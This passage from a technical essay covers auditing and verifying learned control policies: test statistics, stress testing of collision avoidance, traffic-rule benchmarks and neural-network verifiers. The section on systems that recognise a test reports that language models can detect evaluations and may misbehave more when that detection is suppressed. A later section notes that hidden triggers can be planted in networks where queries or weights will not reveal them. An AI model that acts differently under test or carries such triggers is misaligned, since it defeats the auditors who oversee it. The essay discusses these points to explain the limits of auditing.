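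Suppose that a policy breaks a rule with probability p in each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

Any larger p would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n is above 30. For smaller samples, the first line of the calculation gives the exact answer. That line gave the 17% in the previous section, where IDx-DR had found all 16 cases of the most advanced eye disease.

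The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one violation and 6.3/n after two. A developer who retrains the network to remove a violation can't count the earlier clean tests towards the new network, because they were run on the old one.

For a violation rate per hour, the same calculation gives 3 divided by the rate:

| Rate to rule out | Hours needed without a violation | Time for one system running day and night |
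|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Aviation authorities use these three rates as ceilings for minor, major and catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults caused it. Authorities do not set such a rate for an item of software, which gets a DAL instead. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from measures such as the rate at which defects are found. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The same paper notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does recommend statistical testing,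 with the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA, considered a requirement that a system fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in ten billion hours on average, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

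Tests that run faster than real time shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli saw little hope in this for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second and already use most of their computer's capacity. Speed is less of an obstacle for small networks. If a collision-avoidance network makes one decision a second, 3 billion hours contain about 11 trillion decisions, which a graphics processor evaluating ten million a second would finish in under two weeks. But another program would have to generate the 11 trillion situations and judge every answer. The bound would also apply to the simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic in the ways that cause failures.

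Another hope was to extrapolate a program's reliability from the effect of earlier repairs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, the chance that a program would fail on a given input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years.

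A third proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than independent failures would produce. Butler and Finelli add that tests cannot establish independence at the level required. Two versions could fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times the acceptable rate, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. The same difficulty affects any design that relies on several networks to check one another, such as the runway system with three cameras.

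### How many miles a car must drive

Road safety has a less demanding target, because human drivers have accidents much more often than airliners do. In the United States they caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to support three claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
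|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (if none occur) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the 3/n bound. The third row allows for a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest figure in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the largest. Robotaxi fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* cites more than 14 million trips by Waymo's cars in 2025. But those trips carried passengers, so they came too late to inform the decision to let the cars on the road.

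*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, and it matters little for the figures of 8.8 and 11 billion, because a fleet would have close to 100 deaths over either distance. It does matter for much safer cars. For a car 90% safer than a human driver, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 31 million miles, ignoring the chance that the test misses a real improvement. Even with no deaths, a test of that length could not rule out the human rate, since that takes 275 million miles.

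Another criticism is that these calculations ignore everything known about a car before it is driven. A researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues made this point on a mailing list in December 2025 (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is either ten times safer than people or half as safe, and that it drives 50 million miles without a death. An auditor who was 90% sure of the better case beforehand should now be 96% sure, and one who was 50% sure should be 74% sure. The miles raised both auditors' confidence, but much of that confidence came from other sources, such as development records. The same researcher says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

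### Getting more from each test

Most hours of driving or flying contain nothing difficult, so testers try to focus on the situations that matter. A scenario library is a list of such situations. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* reports a field test of 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations, while a monitor compared their paths with encoded traffic law. Of the 20 systems, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians.

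These figures count systems that committed at least one violation under provocation, so they cannot be converted into violations per mile. A library also provides no evidence about situations its compilers left out.

Importance sampling can estimate a policy's real failure rate from tests that make rare conditions more common. Suppose that one trip in 1,000 is on ice, and that a policy fails on one icy trip in 100 and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so a tester who simulated ordinary trips would rarely see a failure. If the tester makes half of the trips icy, a failure occurs about every 200 trips. Ice is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. In 20,000 trips the tester would see about 100 failures, which count as 0.2. The estimated rate is therefore 0.2 in 20,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the real rate.

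The method requires the tester to know how common ice is. If the tester assumes that one trip in 1,000 is icy but the true figure is one in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The tester also has to guess correctly which conditions cause failures, because the extra icy trips leave fewer tests for everything else.

### Searching for failures

A search program can look for failures directly, using each result to choose the next test. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this idea to prototypes of ACAS X for crewed aircraft while the FAA was still developing it. These prototypes used tables and gave vertical advisories, but the method needs no access to a system's internals, so it works equally well on a network. It treats the search itself as a problem for reinforcement learning:

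1. The simulator places the aircraft on paths that could bring them close together. Each aircraft carries the collision-avoidance software.
2. Second by second, the search program chooses the random numbers that determine how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory.
3. It earns more reward for manoeuvres that are more probable, according to a model based on radar records of real flights.
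4. At the end it earns a large reward if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Otherwise it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed.
5. It repeats the encounter many times, concentrating on choices that earned more.

The search looks for the most probable way to reach a collision. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none.

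Neither percentage is a collision rate. In almost six million random simulated encounters, a later prototype had near collisions in 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS. Most failures the search found required very unusual flying, such as a pilot steering hard against an advisory for several seconds before obeying it. But one type exposed a design weakness. Aircraft coordinate their advisories in pairs, and in rare cases three aircraft received conflicting messages and were all told to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

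In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either no near collision was possible or the search missed one, and the results don't show which. Lee and colleagues also simulated perfect sensors, so they could not have found failures caused by sensor noise.

Similar tools search for breaches of traffic law. *ROMAN* (2026) produced 56% more violations of encoded Chinese traffic laws than LawBreaker and 8% more than ABLE, both earlier tools. These counts can be used to compare search tools, but a high count may reflect either an effective search or a driving system that often breaks the law.

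### Tests without an answer key

A tester also needs to know which decisions are wrong. If a reference logic exists, differential testing makes this easy, because a program can run both systems on the same inputs and report every disagreement. Collins Aerospace could check its cruise-altitude network against the old algorithm this way.

Lee and colleagues extended the method to whole encounters. They ran ACAS X in one simulator and TCAS in another, starting from the same random numbers, and rewarded the search for finding near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The search returned 27,000 paths, of which 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X only. When they swapped the systems, 39 paths ended in a near collision with TCAS only. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time to respond if an aircraft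 is climbing or descending fast. Neither system defines the right answer, so a person still has to judge each disagreement.

Metamorphic testing works when there is no reference at all. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the decision, and checks that it does:

| Policy | Change to the input | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Mirror the whole encounter, including the previous advisory | "Strong left" becomes "strong right" |
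| Insulin dosing | Raise the glucose reading only | The dose does not fall |
| Credit scoring | Raise the applicant's income only | An approval does not become a refusal |

A violation shows that at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one. A useless policy can also pass. A network that always answers "clear of conflict" passes the mirror test every time, and so does one that makes the same mistake on both sides. Someone must also justify each expected effect. The mirror test would be wrong for cars, for example, because traffic keeps to one side of the road.

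### Learned drivers scored against traffic rules

The results of a test depend heavily on the mix of situations in it. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. They trained a network to turn a camera image and a text description of the car's state into steering and throttle commands. It learned from about 16,000 simulated images by imitating a hand-written driving program. They then encoded parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and giving way, and scored the network against them on about 3,600 new images. After that, they trained it further with the rule scores as part of its reward.

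| Rule and condition | Pass rate after imitation | Pass rate after further training (best version) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed, clear weather | 100% | 100% |
| Safe speed, poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Safe speed, ice | 43.6% | 100% |
| Following distance | 75–87%, depending on conditions | 2–4 points higher |
| Giving way to pedestrians | 0% | 100% |
| Overall | 92.9% | 97.6% |

The first network violated the rules in only 7.1% of cases overall, but it never slowed down for a pedestrian who had priority. Those cases can have made up at most 7.1% of the test, or the overall violation rate would have been higher. On a test set with more of them, the same network would have scored much worse. The failures on ice came partly from the program the network imitated, which did not always obey the rules itself.

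The improvement after further training is real, but it shows less than it appears to. Training and testing used the same encoded rules and the same separate model to read road conditions from each image, so a mistake in the rules or that model would have affected both training and testing. The test was also open-loop, using a formula that projected the car's motion a short time ahead and ignored tyre slip. The 100% result on ice therefore shows that the car kept below a chosen speed, but not that it could stop.

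*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) runs closed-loop tests, in which the car's decisions affect what happens next. It encodes 34 road signs and has 5,800 test scenes built on real Moscow street layouts. In many scenes the forbidden road is the shortest route, so a car would gain by ignoring the sign. To pass, a car must obey the sign and reach its destination.

Three learned planners that had no explicit access to the sign rules passed 2.9%, 3.2% and 5.9% of the time. Versions of a hand-written planner did little better, at 7.2–9.0%, because their code contained no rules about signs either. The researchers then gave one learned planner the identity of each sign and trained it on lawful driving, which raised its pass rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. It violated a sign in only 3.4% of scenes, and in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination, sometimes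 because it crashed or left the road.

The usual measures of driving quality would not have revealed the problem. The planner that passed only 2.9% of the time had the best overall driving score of the untrained group and reached its destination most often.

Smirnova and colleagues also repeated 580 scenes with the signs still in place but their identity hidden. The trained planner's compliance fell from 90% to 29%, which is good evidence that it had been responding to the signs. Compliance at pedestrian crossings stayed at 100%, probably because the road markings and the pedestrians were enough. The tests supplied each sign to the planner as data, so they did not measure whether a camera would have recognised it. They also mostly tested one rule at a time.

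The 3/n bound applies separately to each condition, so a policy that passes 3,000 tests, of which 30 are on ice, could still fail on nearly 10% of icy roads. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. The 5,800 scenes in TrafficSignBench are ten variations on each of 580 maps. If a planner passed them all, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.05% if every scene were independent, but 0.5% if the variations on each map always passed or failed together.

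### Systems that recognise a test

All of these calculations hold only if a system behaves the same way in a test as it would in the same situation in real use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen diesel cars used steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Ten thousand laboratory tests without a violation would have put the violation rate in the laboratory below 0.03%, but that limit would not have applied to driving on the road.

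The defeat device was explicit decision logic, so an inspector with the source code could in principle have found it. A learned policy can acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it or writing code for it. If simulated situations look different from real ones, and training rewards different behaviour in each, the network can learn to tell them apart.

Current language models can often recognise when they are being tested. Some write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Researchers have also suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test and found that some models then misbehaved more often. Evidence that a model recognises a test does not prove that it behaves differently as a result. An auditor also cannot conclude that a model failed to notice a test just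 because its reasoning does not mention one.

### How many queries an audit needs

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The number of queries needed depends on what the auditor wants to find.

Estimating averages takes fairly few samples. If a lender approves about half of its applicants, an auditor needs about 4,800 applications from men and 4,800 from women to measure the difference in their approval rates to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin of error would quadruple these numbers.

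Rare behaviour takes more queries to find. By the 3/n rule, an auditor needs about 30,000 random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000. If a model misbehaves only when 40 yes-or-no details of an application take one particular combination, the auditor needs about 3 trillion. Choosing the queries more cleverly may not help. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that a developer can plant a hidden trigger in a network that no feasible number of queries will reveal, provided that standard digital signatures are secure.

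Access to the weights makes searching for failures much more efficient. The search often uses the gradient, a list of how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly. With the weights, a computer can calculate the whole list using only a few times the computation needed for one decision. Without them, the auditor must change each number in turn. This takes six queries for one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has five input numbers, so a black-box auditor loses little. It takes about 6 million queries for a camera image of 6 million numbers.

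Researchers with access to a model's internal signals can check whether it has recognised a test, and access to its training data may reveal how it learned to do so. Even full access does not guarantee that they will find hidden behaviour, because cryptographers have constructed triggers for some kinds of network that someone with the weights cannot detect.

### Sampling from real use

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by sampling decisions that the system has already made in real use. If the auditor picks them at random afterwards, the system could not have treated them differently from the rest. The 3/n bound then applies to real conditions, including whatever mix of ice and pedestrians the system encountered. Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions in a similar way, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

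Auditing a sample of recorded decisions works only if the records are complete and the auditor, not the developer, chooses the sample. The records must also contain enough information to judge each decision. A log of a car's position and speed will show that it crossed a solid line, but might not show that a lorry was blocking the lane.

Random sampling does not make rare violations easier to find. If a person needed two minutes to judge each decision, the 30,000 in the earlier example would take 1,000 hours. A program could check every decision, but only against rules that someone has managed to encode as formal properties. Random sampling also requires a system that is already in use, so an auditor who must decide whether to approve a new aircraft system cannot rely on it.

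## Proving a property of the network itself

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those that no test has tried. The auditor supplies a network with fixed weights, a region of inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the output (the postcondition). A program called a verifier then searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

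These proofs are open-loop. They can show that a network always advises a right turn in a given situation, but not that the turn prevents a collision.

### Why the problem splits into cases

A ReLU node is either active, when it passes on a positive sum, or inactive, when it outputs zero. If every node's state were fixed, the network's output would be a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard methods could quickly find the lowest value of that sum over the region. But the states depend on the input, and n nodes have up to 2^n combinations. For the 300 nodes of one ACAS Xu network, the limit is about 2 × 10^90.

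Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a method that is always fast. One of these puzzles, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU node can evaluate that clause:

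```
1 - max(0, 1 - (a + b + (1 - c)))
```

The result is 1 if any part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up the results for n clauses can output n only if some choice satisfies every clause. (A few extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) So a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. Auditors can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally quick way to check a claim that none exists.

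### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden nodes. The margin is the score for "turn" minus the score for "clear".

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2)
margin = h1 + 2*h2 - 0.5
```

The rule requires a positive margin whenever x1 is between 0.8 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each node, layer by layer. Here x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the property. It isn't a counterexample either, because no input produces it: h1 is zero only if x2 is at least 0.8, and h2 is zero only if x2 is zero. The method misses this conflict because it bounds h1 and h2 separately, even though both depend on x2.

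Splitting on the state of h1 restores the connection. Node h2 needs no split, because x2 is never negative.

| State of h1 | Condition | Margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | x1 ≥ x2 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | 0.3, at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0 |
| Inactive | x1 ≤ x2 | 2*x2 − 0.5 | 1.1, at x1 = x2 = 0.8 |

Every input falls under one of the two cases, and the margin is positive in both, so the rule holds. If the rule had required a margin of 0.4, the first row would have given a counterexample.

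Branch-and-bound automates this procedure. The verifier computes a quick bound. If the bound is too weak, it splits the problem and repeats the process on each part. It can also split the range of an input. If we cut the range of x2 at 0.25 and 0.5, interval bounds alone give minimum margins of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.5 in the three pieces, which again proves the rule. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. A small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each once would create 2^3072 pieces, so verifiers mostly split on nodes for pictures.

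Better bounds reduce the number of splits, and linear bound propagation obtains them by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. For any slope s between 0 and 1, max(0, z) is at least s × z. Replacing h1 by s × (x1 − x2) shows that the margin is at least s × x1 + (2 − s) × x2 − 0.5, whose lowest value is 0.8 × s − 0.5. A slope of 0 gives −0.5 again, but a slope of 1 gives 0.3, which proves the rule without any split. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

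### Reluplex and the ten ACAS Xu properties

In 2017, Katz and colleagues' program Reluplex verified networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. It belongs to a family of programs called satisfiability solvers, which look for values that meet a list of conditions at once. Reluplex treats the value entering each ReLU node and the value leaving it as separate variables, and it lets them disagree for a while:

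1. It starts with a trial value for every variable.
2. It moves any value that lies outside its permitted range, using simplex, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities.
3. It repairs nodes whose output does not match their input.
4. If it has to repair the same node five times, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case.

Reluplex narrows the range of each variable as it runs, which often shows that a node can have only one state. After splitting on about 10% of the nodes, it often didn't need to split on the rest. In a comparison on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex answered each one within 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within four hours.

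Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu prototype networks. In the table, "clear" stands for "clear of conflict", and the 2017 times are totals over all networks on which Reluplex finished. A 2026 competition checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks.

| | What the network must do | Result in 2017 | Hours in 2017 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score "clear" better than a fixed threshold | Held on 41 networks, 4 unfinished | 110 | Holds on all 45 |
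| 2 | Similar situation: never score "clear" worst | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 | Holds on 6, fails on 39 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never advise "clear" | Held on 42 | 7.8 | Holds on 42, fails on 3 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower: never advise "clear" | Held on 42 | 3.5 | Holds on 42, fails on 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | Held | 5.4 | Holds |
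| 6 | Intruder far away: advise "clear" | Held | 50 | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | Unfinished | – | Fails |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "clear" or "weak left" | Failed | 11 | Fails |
| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": advise "strong left" | Held | 28 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away (a different network from property 6): advise "clear" | Held | 5.5 | Holds |

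A network can fail a property because the property is wrong. Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, exposed a fault in the network. On that input, the network disagreed with the look-up table, which confirmed a discrepancy that engineers had already seen in simulation and planned to remove by retraining.

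The 2026 column needs the same care. Of its 47 failures, 39 concern property 2, and six come from applying properties 3 and 4 to three networks that the original definitions left out. Only the other two, which are failures of properties 7 and 8, break a rule as originally written and have no similar explanation.

### The 2026 competition

The figures for 2026 come from an annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen verifiers attempted 30 sets of problems, called benchmarks, with 3,618 problems in all. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 25 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

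The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a French tool called PyRAT each settled all 186 problems, most of them in under five seconds each, and the slowest recorded time was 25 seconds. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, took Vibecheck about eight seconds. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in less than half a second. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

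The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights and biases per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
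| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verifiers had no trouble with the largest network in the contest, partly because some of its properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. On another benchmark, built from image classifiers that had proved difficult in earlier runs, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems, and no other verifier did better.

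### Wrong answers and rounding

On the main track, eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without giving a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. A verifier called Agate did so 955 times, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug.

The organisers could catch these errors by running counterexamples through the network. A false claim that a property holds is much harder to catch. On the vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may use a better method, but it gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed most problems with a known counterexample, so a verifier that always answered "holds" would probably have received full marks.

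SobolBox, another entrant, samples the network and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within bounds. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are not proofs, but the competition still credited it with 115 verified ACAS Xu properties. An auditor therefore has to ask how a verifier reached the result "verified". A second, independent verifier would help. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to make verifiers output a proof that a separate program can check.

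Rounding is a less obvious source of error. Most of the mathematics behind verifiers assumes exact numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues say this "does not guarantee soundness", meaning the program could still report a proof of something false. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

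The competition used to allow for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated a condition of the problem by a tiny amount. A property could therefore hold as written but fail under the loosened conditions, so one verifier could prove it while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property without any allowance, the counterexample counts in full. If it does so only with an allowance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise another verifier that claimed a proof.

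Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule as a compromise because even the fixed program rounds its results. The rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable on one setup, but they might still differ on another computer.

A proof about a network can likewise fail to hold for the program on an aircraft. Suppose the rule in the hand-worked example required a margin of at least 0.3. The proof shows that the lowest margin is exactly 0.3, so the rule holds. But a computer that stores numbers in 16 bits rounds 0.8 to about 0.7998 and calculates a margin of about 0.2998, which breaks the rule. An error of that size wouldn't break the original rule, which only requires a positive margin. An auditor could therefore ask for proof that the network exceeds the required margin by some amount, and for evidence that the installed network's outputs never differ from the verified network's by enough to break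 the rule.

### A network with no reference table

For most policies trained by reinforcement learning, engineers have no table to compare against, so they must write down what they expect and check whether the policy complies. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises one such case, in which engineers from Collins Aerospace and Boeing used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network.

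The network satisfied one of the two expected properties: when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, it always turns its own aircraft away from the intruder. It violated the other, because it does not turn away when an approaching intruder is already at the minimum distance. Simulation might have missed this failure, since a policy that usually keeps the aircraft apart would seldom reach that situation. Marabou analyses single decisions, so it cannot determine whether such a late turn would prevent a collision.

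Cofer, who works for Collins, is fairly optimistic about small networks. If a network has a few numerical inputs with known limits, Cofer thinks manufacturers could use proofs, other mathematical arguments or extremely dense testing to show that it has no unintended behaviour, and so support an application even at DAL A. Cofer excludes camera-based networks because they are too large and their requirements are too hard to state. EASA's initial exclusion of learned models at DAL A and B covers small networks too.

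### Bounding the probability of a violation

A single counterexample disproves the property, but it doesn't show whether the network breaks the rule at one isolated point or throughout a third of the input region. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability that the network satisfies the property, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

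Their program divides the input region into boxes and computes linear bounds for each one. It labels a box "safe" if the bounds prove that every input in it satisfies the property, "unsafe" if they prove that every input breaks it, and "undecided" otherwise. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability that an input satisfies the property, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The program then takes the undecided box with the highest probability, samples inputs from it to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, splits the box along that boundary, and repeats.

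Li and colleagues applied this to property 2 on nine ACAS Xu networks. The probability of a violation is between 2.8% and 7.7% for one network and at most 1.5% for another, even though the competition's verifiers easily find counterexamples for the second. Each calculation took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. They describe property 2 as a ban on choosing "clear", which would be a strange rule when the intruder is distant and slow. The low violation rates fit the original property much better, which is that "clear" must not score worst.

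Random sampling would give a narrower range than the limits from Li and colleagues. With 10,000 inputs from the same distribution, an auditor could estimate a violation rate of 4% to within about 0.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The limits from Li and colleagues avoid the risk of an unlucky sample, and the unsafe boxes show the auditor where the violations are. Both approaches depend on the assumed distribution. A bell curve is a common model of sensor noise, but it does not describe how often aircraft meet at each distance and angle.

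The method also works less well as the number of inputs grows. Li and colleagues tried it on nine-input networks that control a simulated rocket landing. It left 8% of the probability undecided in the best case and 65% in the worst case, where the limits were almost useless.

### Small input changes and written rules

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given input if every input within a small distance of it gets the same decision. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points for one ACAS Xu network. For one of those points, they proved that the advisory stayed the same when each input value changed by up to 0.025 on the network's internal scale, and found that changes of up to 0.05 could alter it.

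Researchers favour this property largely because nobody has to write a rule for it. The precondition is a small range around each pixel value, and the postcondition is the correct answer for the original picture. A rule such as "give way to pedestrians" cannot be translated into pixels in this way. Small regions are also easier to verify because most nodes keep the same state throughout.

Some of the changes are very small. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Robustness also does not imply correctness, since a network that always answered "clear" would be perfectly robust.

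Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list such networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. One trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale classifies 84% of pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66%. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classifies 57% correctly, and robustness was proved for 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these pictures correctly.

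Other benchmarks come closer to written requirements. Collins contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties to be verified require the prediction to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings do, and others require it to move in the right direction as the readings change. Several verifiers settled all 62 problems. The competition also adopted a new format that lets a property refer to two networks at once. A manufacturer might use it to prove that a retrained network's output never differs from the old network's by more than a stated amount.

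When a network takes camera images as input, an auditor can put a second network in front of it to generate those images. In a driving benchmark, the generator produces a picture of the road from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle ahead. The network under test estimates that distance from the picture. The auditor can then state a property in metres, such as that the estimate must be close to the true distance. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to fog if the generator never produces fog.

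These methods are far from able to handle language models, but one benchmark is based on a legal rule about chatbots. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, so a chatbot has to recognise the question however the user phrases it. The benchmark uses a language model to convert many phrasings of each question into lists of 30 numbers, then takes the smallest box that contains them all. The property holds if a small classifier recognises every point in the box. Including similar problems about medical questions, the benchmark has 1,080 properties, of which 418 hold and 662 fail.

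A failure may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. A more serious limitation is that a proof covers about 4,000 weights in the classifier but not the language model that turned the sentences into numbers, so a new phrasing could land outside the box and go unrecognised.

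## Proving safety over time and agreement with a reference table

A network can obey a rule at every decision and still fail to produce the result the rule was written for. Property 3 in the previous section forbids "clear" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would weave along nearly its original course and hit the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks".

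Closed-loop verification adds a model of how the aircraft move, so each advisory affects the situation the network responds to next. The verifier searches for any permitted starting position that leads to a near mid-air collision, which for ACAS Xu means less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 prototype networks avoid such collisions at every speed they were trained for. They made several assumptions that favour the networks:

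- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The controlled aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. On "clear of conflict" it flies straight.
- The sensors make no errors.
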